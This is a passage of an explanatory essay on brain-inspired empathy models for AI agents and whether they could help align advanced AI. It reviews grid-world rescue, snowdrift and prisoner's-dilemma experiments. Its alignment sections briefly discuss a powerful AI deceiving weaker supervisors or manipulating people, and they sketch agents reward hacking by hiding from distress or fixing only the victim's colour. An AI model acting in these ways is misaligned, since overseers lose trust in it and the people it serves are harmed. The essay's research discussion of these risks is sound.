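The network must also prevent an observer from turning red itself. Its motor module includes two groups of neurons named after brain regions: the supplementary motor area (SMA), which starts sequences of movements, and the primary motor cortex (M1), which directs the muscles. Only SMA neurons can activate M1 neurons. When the agent itself is in pain, its emotion neurons activate the SMA neurons, which activate M1. When it sees another agent turn red, inhibitory connections from perception suppress the SMA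 neurons, so M1 stays silent and the observer stays green. The M1 neurons are called anti-mirror neurons because their activity distinguishes the agent's own pain from another's.

Feng, Zeng and Lu believe they were the first to reproduce the emergence of both mirror and anti-mirror neurons in a spiking network. The mirror neurons depend on what the agent experiences in training. The anti-mirror neurons result more from the design, because the researchers chose in advance which neurons perception would inhibit and made M1 depend entirely on those neurons.

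### The rescue task

Feng, Zeng and Lu based their test on the experiment in which rats freed a trapped cagemate. Walls separated a danger zone from a safe zone. The trained agent, A, started in the safe zone, which contained a switch that opened a passage between the zones. A second agent, B, wandered around the danger zone and could not reach the switch.

Eventually B hit the dangerous object and turned red, which activated A's pain neurons. At first A touched the switch only by accident. This opened the passage, B moved to safety and turned green, and A's shared pain stopped. The program counted this relief as a reward, and A stored the result in a table of how much reward to expect from each move. With repetition, A learned to take the shortest route to the switch.

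The agent received no separate reward for rescuing B. The experiment therefore shows that shared pain can be enough to teach an agent a helpful action, at least when the agent has no other goal and the action has almost no downside for it. Feng, Zeng and Lu illustrate the process with example runs and recordings of the spikes, but they don't report a success rate or a comparison with an agent that lacked the empathy network.

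### A second model with a goal of its own

In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024, revised November 2025), Zhao, Feng and colleagues made helping agent B compete with agent A's own goal. Agent A now had a target worth 10 points and lost 1 point with every step. It could relieve B's distress by going to another square in the grid, but going there first usually made the journey longer.

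The network again has emotion, motor and perception modules, but experience now strengthens the connections among all three. Zhao and colleagues do not describe any anti-mirror neurons. Their main addition is a group of simulated dopamine neurons. In the brain, dopamine helps to signal whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. In the model, the neurons for distress inhibit the dopamine neurons, whether the distress is A's own or comes from seeing B. The program calculates the reward as follows, where *S* is the dopamine neurons' firing rate and *P* is the predicted rate:

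δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2 × δ(t)

empathy reward = 30 × δ(t)

total reward = task reward + empathy reward

Suppose distress has kept both the firing rate and the prediction at 0, and relief then raises the firing rate to 0.3. The difference, δ, is 0.3, and the empathy reward is 9. The prediction then rises to 0.06, so if the firing rate stays the same, the next empathy reward is 7.2. The agent receives the largest reward when B's distress ends, and smaller ones as its prediction approaches the new firing rate.

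The total reward changes the connections between neurons that represent the agent's situation and neurons that represent its possible actions. The situation includes A's position and whether it currently shares B's distress. A group of 50 neurons stands for each action, and the agent takes the action whose group fires most. Since a reward may arrive some time after the action that earned it, each connection keeps a trace, *e*, of recent spike timing. This trace fades with a time constant, τₑ, of 10 milliseconds:

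Δe = −e/τₑ + Δw(STDP)

Δw = total reward × Δe

A positive reward thus strengthens the connections that have just contributed to the action, and a negative one weakens them.

The designers chose the multiplier of 30 in the empathy reward to make relief count heavily relative to the agent's own task. They based the rewards on a moral principle they adopted for the agents, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress".

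### How much empathy does it take to help?

Zhao and colleagues varied the empathy level by adding inhibitory connections to the emotion neurons. They measured it as the firing rate of the neurons for negative emotion. They also defined an "altruistic preference", the empathy reward divided by the sum of the empathy and task rewards, and found that the agent began to help once this exceeded 0.473. With a task reward of 10, the empathy reward *x* at that point satisfies:

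x / (x + 10) = 0.473, so x = 4.73 / 0.527 ≈ 9

The agent can help first and then reach its target, so it still earns its own 10 points and helping only takes extra steps. The threshold of 0.473 therefore probably depends on the size of the grid and how the agent learns, and there is no reason to expect the same value in other setups.

Training lasted 2,000 episodes. Once training had settled, an agent with an empathy level of 95% helped in all 10 out of every 10 episodes, while an agent at 70% helped in 5 to 9, one at 45% in 3 to 6, and one at 10% in none. In one example, an agent at the highest level was close to its own target when B became distressed, and turned back to help. An agent at 0% was two squares from relieving B and four from its own target, but went straight to the target.

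Distance made almost no difference at levels of 80% and above, but agents at intermediate levels helped much less often when B's relief was far away. Zhao and colleagues compare this with a 2021 experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave more weight to others' interests. This resemblance adds little support for the model as an account of people, because more firing in the model's emotion neurons produces a larger empathy reward, which by definition raises the altruistic preference.

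### The snowdrift game

The next experiment tested whether empathy would help a group share an unpleasant job. Three agents faced 10 snowdrifts. Each time an agent cleared a drift, all three received 6 points, but that agent lost 4. It therefore gained only 2 points while the others gained 6 each, so each agent did best if another cleared the snow. If nobody did, they all got nothing. The agents began in a negative emotional state because of the snow, and clearing a drift also distressed the agent that did it.

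Zhao and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. They also restricted the agents' view from the full 8×8 grid to a 5×5 or 3×3 area. The table gives the average number of drifts cleared when all three agents had the same empathy level.

| Empathy level | Full view | 5×5 view | 3×3 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.53 | 8.22 | 6.79 |
| 75% | 8.42 | 7.89 | 5.99 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 6.00 | 4.91 |
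| 25% | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The most empathic agents did worse as their view shrank, presumably because they could not respond to distress they did not see. But agents at 50% empathy cleared the most snow with the 5×5 view, and slightly more with the 3×3 view than with the full one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents at intermediate levels rely on others to do the work, and that seeing less of the others makes them act themselves.

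Pairing agents with different empathy levels gave some support to this explanation. An agent at 75% cleared less snow when its partner was at 100%, since it could leave the work to the partner. It often waited for a partner at 50% to clear a drift and show distress before clearing one itself. It worked almost as steadily as an agent at 100% when its partner was at 0% or 25% and did little.

The team also compared its model with four other methods. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns which actions bring reward, cleared 4.28 drifts on average. An "empathic" DQN, which simulates being in the other agent's position, cleared 4.59. Agents with a penalty for unequal rewards cleared 6.2, and agents that shared their rewards cleared 6.71. The lab's model cleared about 8.5.

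These figures do not show how much of the advantage comes from empathy. With empathy set to zero, the lab's agents cleared only 0.29 drifts, far fewer than the ordinary DQN, which has no empathy either. A purely selfish agent should still clear a drift that nobody else will, because it gains 2 points. The two programs must therefore differ in other ways that affect the result. Comparing the lab's agents at different empathy levels is more informative, because the learning method stays the same.

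### Two robots

The last experiment used two small humanoid Nao robots. It drew on a design from *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (Feng and Zeng, 2022), which was meant to help robots protect themselves. A blue robot first moved its arm freely and learned what normal movement was like. Then a person forced the arm to bend, which put the robot in an "injured" state that the program treated as pain. When someone later bent a red robot's arm, the blue robot called out "Stop it!"

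Zhao and colleagues fed the red robot's joint signals directly into the blue robot's perception module, in the same form as the signals from its own arm, so the blue robot did not recognise the injury by sight. An animal or person observing an injury has to connect the sight of someone else's body with the feeling of their own, a step that was skipped here. The experiment shows that the network can control a physical robot's response, but not that the robot can perceive another's pain.

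### How much of the 2002 model is in the agents?

The lab kept the central idea of Preston and de Waal's model, that perceiving another's state automatically activates the observer's own representation of that state. The agents also reproduce an extreme form of the past-experience effect, one of the five effects in the 2002 article. An agent that had never been in pain would not have learned to connect red with pain, so seeing a red companion would not activate its own representation of pain. In the original model, however, an observer who lacks the exact experience can still draw on similar ones.

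The brain regions the 2022 model imitates are closer to the Parma researchers' view of mirror neurons than to Preston and de Waal's, because the model's signal must pass through the motor module before reaching the emotion module.

The agents have nothing equivalent to the role of attention in the original theory. They cannot look away from a distressed companion to avoid sharing its distress, and the researchers imposed the smaller views in the snowdrift game. The basic empathy network also doesn't represent what caused the distress, so seeing red has the same effect whether the other agent has hit something or turned red for no reason. In Preston and de Waal's theory, an observer who sees a friend drop a hot pan would also draw on knowledge of stoves and burns.

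The agents also don't represent one another as individuals. Agent A responds to B as it would to any other red agent, however long they have been together, so the model cannot produce the effect of familiarity. Feng, Zeng and Lu cite Preston and de Waal's 2017 reply to Rizzolatti and Caruana for the perception-action mechanism, and that article is about this personal side of empathy.

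## Do these agents show altruism, and could the method help align advanced AI?

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions, including in situations their developers did not foresee. Zeng's lab presents its empathy models as early steps towards this. The 2024 agents show altruistic behaviour, since agent A gives up points to relieve agent B. It is less clear whether they have an altruistic motive, which would mean wanting B's good for its own sake. The motive matters for alignment because it affects what an agent does once helping is no longer the easiest way to get its reward.

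### The case for inner motives

Developers often align language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, argue that this will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every domain, because people could not judge its work well enough to give useful feedback. Weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, which has worked to some extent in experiments with existing models, but a stronger system might deceive its supervisor without being caught. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues also argue that an AI trained on rules does not understand the reasons for them, so it may fail in cases the rules do not cover.

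They propose to start with a sense of self. An AI would first learn to perceive its own body, gather experiences and recognise what its actions cause. It would then use this knowledge to infer what others think and share what they feel, and later develop moral intuition and reasoning. They base this partly on evolution, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and groups. Zeng's undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, describe this as a change from "passive" value alignment to "active" moral AI.

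Zeng made the same case in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator for People's Daily. China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng said that AI must go "from being ethically compliant to having morality", and that slowing down would be better than neglecting safety.

Zeng and colleagues would combine empathy with automated checks for misaligned values, limits that the AI may never cross, and human oversight in which people make the final decisions. This is partly because an AI that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them. They also expect human values to change, with people and superintelligent systems eventually shaping shared values together. This makes success harder to judge, because an AI that helps set the values it is judged by could change them to fit its own behavior.

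Evidence is mixed on whether training from outside generalises poorly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older versions of Anthropic's Claude on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. But they also found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

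### Whose distress does the agent relieve?

Zhao and colleagues call their agent's motivation intrinsic and altruistic because A learns to help by relieving a distress it shares with B. But in their experiments, A has no other way to end this distress. A is like the students in Batson's experiment who expected to watch all ten rounds of shocks, and who might have helped either out of concern for the other person or to end their own distress.

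A better test would give A a way to escape, such as a screen in the grid that hid B from view. Going behind the screen would add two steps to A's journey, while relieving B would add six, and A loses 1 point per step. Either choice would stop A's distress neurons from firing and bring the same empathy reward, so hiding would leave A four points better off. The reward formula therefore predicts that A would learn to hide, which would suggest personal distress.

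Researchers could then give A a memory, so that its distress continued behind the screen until B was safe. If A went to help, this would at least show that its motivation depended on what it remembered about B and not only on what it saw. A sceptic could still say that A was seeking relief from distress it could not escape, which is also an objection to Batson's interpretation.

Another test would separate B's welfare from its colour. One square could turn B green but leave it in danger, while another could bring B to safety but leave it red for a while. The current agent would probably learn to prefer the first square, because its perception neurons respond to colour. This would be reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward instead of doing what its designers intended.

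An advanced AI with the same kind of motive might avoid people who are suffering, or stop them from complaining. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours compassion over empathy as a goal for AI, partly because empathy can bring personal distress and favouritism towards one's own group.

### Who decides that helping comes first?

The lab contrasts inner motives with rules imposed from outside, but it chose how much the inner motive would count. With its multiplier of 30, an empathy reward of 9 would outweigh a detour of up to eight steps. With a multiplier of 10, the agent would share B's distress just as strongly, but the same relief would bring a reward of 3, which would outweigh a detour of only two steps.

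The lab has also changed its moral description of this scheme. The first version of the paper, from October 2024, called it utilitarian, which would mean judging actions by everyone's total welfare. The revised version calls it deontological, which would mean acting from duty. The three approaches can be written as follows:

- Utilitarian: choose the action with the highest value of A's welfare + B's welfare.
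- Deontological: help whenever B is in distress, whatever A's own task is worth.
- The lab's agent: choose the action with the highest value of A's task reward + 30 × the change in A's dopamine signal.

The lab's formula doesn't match either moral theory. It counts A's relief instead of B's welfare, and it lets a large enough penalty outweigh helping, which a strict duty would not. The most empathic agents act as if they had a duty only because their empathy reward exceeds the penalty for any detour in that small grid.

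People did not choose their motives either, since evolution and upbringing shaped them, so a defender could fairly call an agent's motive "inner" if it keeps working without further instructions. Developers would still have to choose the right motive and the right strength for it, which is much of the original alignment problem.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, make the choice explicit. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The agent values each outcome as follows, where the designers set λ between 0 and 1:

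value = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does. The simulations roughly matched this. When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in about 20% of rounds at 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

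In the same experiment, agents that learned to predict their partners but had no concern for them (a λ of 0) never achieved mutual cooperation. Pairs with the same ability to predict and a λ of 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. This supports the lab's view that an AI needs a motive to help as well as an understanding of others, but in this model the designers again supplied the motive.

### Faked distress and selfish partners

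Anyone who can fake signs of distress can manipulate an agent that responds to them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a deceptive version of agent B, which had a 50% chance of showing distress when it was safe. It also kept moving after each rescue and could get into real trouble again. Agent A had an empathy level of 95%. The table shows the results of 10 trials of up to 100 steps each. The cost is an average per trial, and the other columns are totals.

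| Condition | Average cost | Genuine rescues | Responses to faked distress | Trials in which A reached its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive B, no defence | −60.9 | 124 | 63 | 4 |
| Deceptive B, with defence | −10.8 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Honest B | −12.0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without a defence, about a third of A's help went to an agent that did not need it, and A failed to reach its own goal in six trials. Some of A's extra effort went to rescues that were needed, because B kept returning to danger.

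The defence added cognitive empathy, so that agent A also compared B's surroundings with the situations in which A itself had felt distress. If B turned red where nothing could have hurt it, A ignored the signal. The lab had already worked on this kind of reasoning in *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), where agents stepped in when they recognised that another agent's mistaken beliefs were leading it into danger.

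The defence stopped every deception in the test, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it worked because the deception was crude and that subtler deception would be harder to counter. They also do not report how often A ignored genuine distress. An agent that checks others' distress against its own experience might dismiss any suffering whose cause it has never encountered, such as a person's grief or hidden illness.

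A partner can also exploit an empathic agent without deceiving it. When Albarracin and colleagues paired a selfish agent with an empathic one (λ = 0.6), the empathic agent kept cooperating while its partner kept defecting, and fell behind by an average of 4.99 points per round. It could predict its partner's behaviour, but even if defection was certain, cooperating was worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 to it and defecting only 1. To avoid exploitation, an agent's concern would have to depend partly on how others behave, or people would have to limit what it may give away.

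### Would the empathy extend to people?

The lab's agents share one kind of body and one colour code, and its two robots also shared joint signals. An AI and a person would have much less in common. Preston and de Waal's model ties empathy to similarity and past experience, so an AI that has never been hungry, ill or bereaved would have little experience to help it understand such states, and might project its own states onto people. For example, the lab's first model counts movement errors as pain, but these have little to do with most human suffering.

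Human values also involve more than an absence of distress. A child who cries during a vaccination gives the kind of signal the agents learn to stop, but most parents would not want a robot to interrupt the nurse. Zhao and colleagues recognise some of this. Their model covers only visible expressions of emotion, and they leave cultural differences in how people express empathy, as well as conflicts between moral norms, for later work.

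Zeng and colleagues suggest that an AI that acquires a self and empathy early will still feel for people and weaker AIs as it grows more powerful, because it will have internalised its own experiences. The perception-action model only partly supports this idea. The AI's past experience would help it empathise, but becoming less like people would make empathy harder, and no experiment has tested which effect would be stronger.

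### Imagining what another could do

A later study from the lab, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), answers some of these objections by replacing shared distress with an estimate of the other's prospects. Its task comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the study's grid world, the agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 with each step. It can smash the vats next to it, some of which contain a trapped person, but the task itself offers no points for rescuing people or sparing vats. An agent that walks into a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, so it can learn how being trapped affects its own prospects.

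To estimate those prospects, the program invents 30 random sets of rewards for the same grid. For each set *i*, the agent learns a value, *Q*ᵢ, which is roughly how much of the imagined reward it could still collect after taking a given action in a given state. An agent that can move around has more chances to collect these rewards than one stuck in a vat. The program then applies the same values to the other's position:

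empathy reward = average over *i* of [*Q*ᵢ(other's state, action) − *Q*ᵢ(other's state, doing nothing)]

Suppose the trapped person's position has an average value of 40 if the agent does nothing and 60 if it breaks the vat. The empathy reward for breaking the vat is then 20. A similar formula for the agent's own state counts only losses, and serves as a penalty for harmful side effects such as needless damage. The program combines these with the task reward:

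total reward = (task reward − α × side-effect penalty + β × empathy reward) / ((α + β)/2)

Tong and colleagues tested the agent in six layouts with different parts of the reward switched on. The table shows averages from the last 100 training episodes for three of the layouts.

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | Task + side-effect penalty | Task + empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
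| Nobody trapped, vat on the shortest route: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person trapped away from the route: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Several vats, rescue requires a detour: people rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The agent rescued people who were off its route only when it had the empathy reward, so these rescues were not a by-product of taking a shortcut. In the third layout, it took a longer path to free the person without breaking an empty vat nearby. But in another layout, where nobody was trapped, it left only two-thirds of the vats intact.

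This design gives the agent no shared distress to escape from. Hiding would bring no empathy reward, because the reward depends on how the agent's action changes the other's prospects. Faked distress would not influence the agent, since it ignores expressions. But the designers choose α and β, and when they set both to 1, the agent sometimes smashed empty vats to shorten its route.

The approach also partly allows for empathy between unlike agents, since the other need not share the agent's goal. But it assumes that the same situations are good or bad for both. If the vat held a fish, the agent would presumably let the water out to rescue it, and so harm it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that the agent does not understand human morality.

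Spiking and ordinary neural networks produced similar results, so the helping does not depend on brain-like neurons. The published code is part of BrainCog.

### Other attempts at artificial empathy

Language models have no coloured bodies or grid positions, so researchers who want to give them something like empathy have to work with their internal representations. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) train models so that their representations of themselves and others become more alike, which is close to the central idea of the perception-action model.

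In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) accept that overlap training can produce behaviour that appears aligned, but object that it rests mainly on intuition and requires researchers to identify correctly which activity represents the self and which represents others. Too much overlap could also be a problem, because a helper needs to know whose need it is responding to. The lab's first model included anti-mirror neurons for this purpose.

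Shared representations might also develop without special training. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for them in small networks that learned the cooperative game "Frog and Toad". Patterns resembling mirror neurons appeared when the network was a suitable size and the two characters' outcomes depended on each other. Wyrick argues that a network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately, without sharing representations. If so, greater capability alone may not produce similar patterns in larger systems.

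Kuhn and colleagues start with the earlier problem of how an AI can tell that something in its environment is an agent. Their program adjusts a model of an agent like itself to fit what it observes. In a 15×15 grid, they gave it a model that had learned to collect food and had it observe another agent heading for the lower-left edge while a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the program could imitate the first agent almost as well as that agent performed the task itself, despite the decoy. So far the program only infers what others are trying to do, and they leave combining another agent's aims with the program's own to future work.
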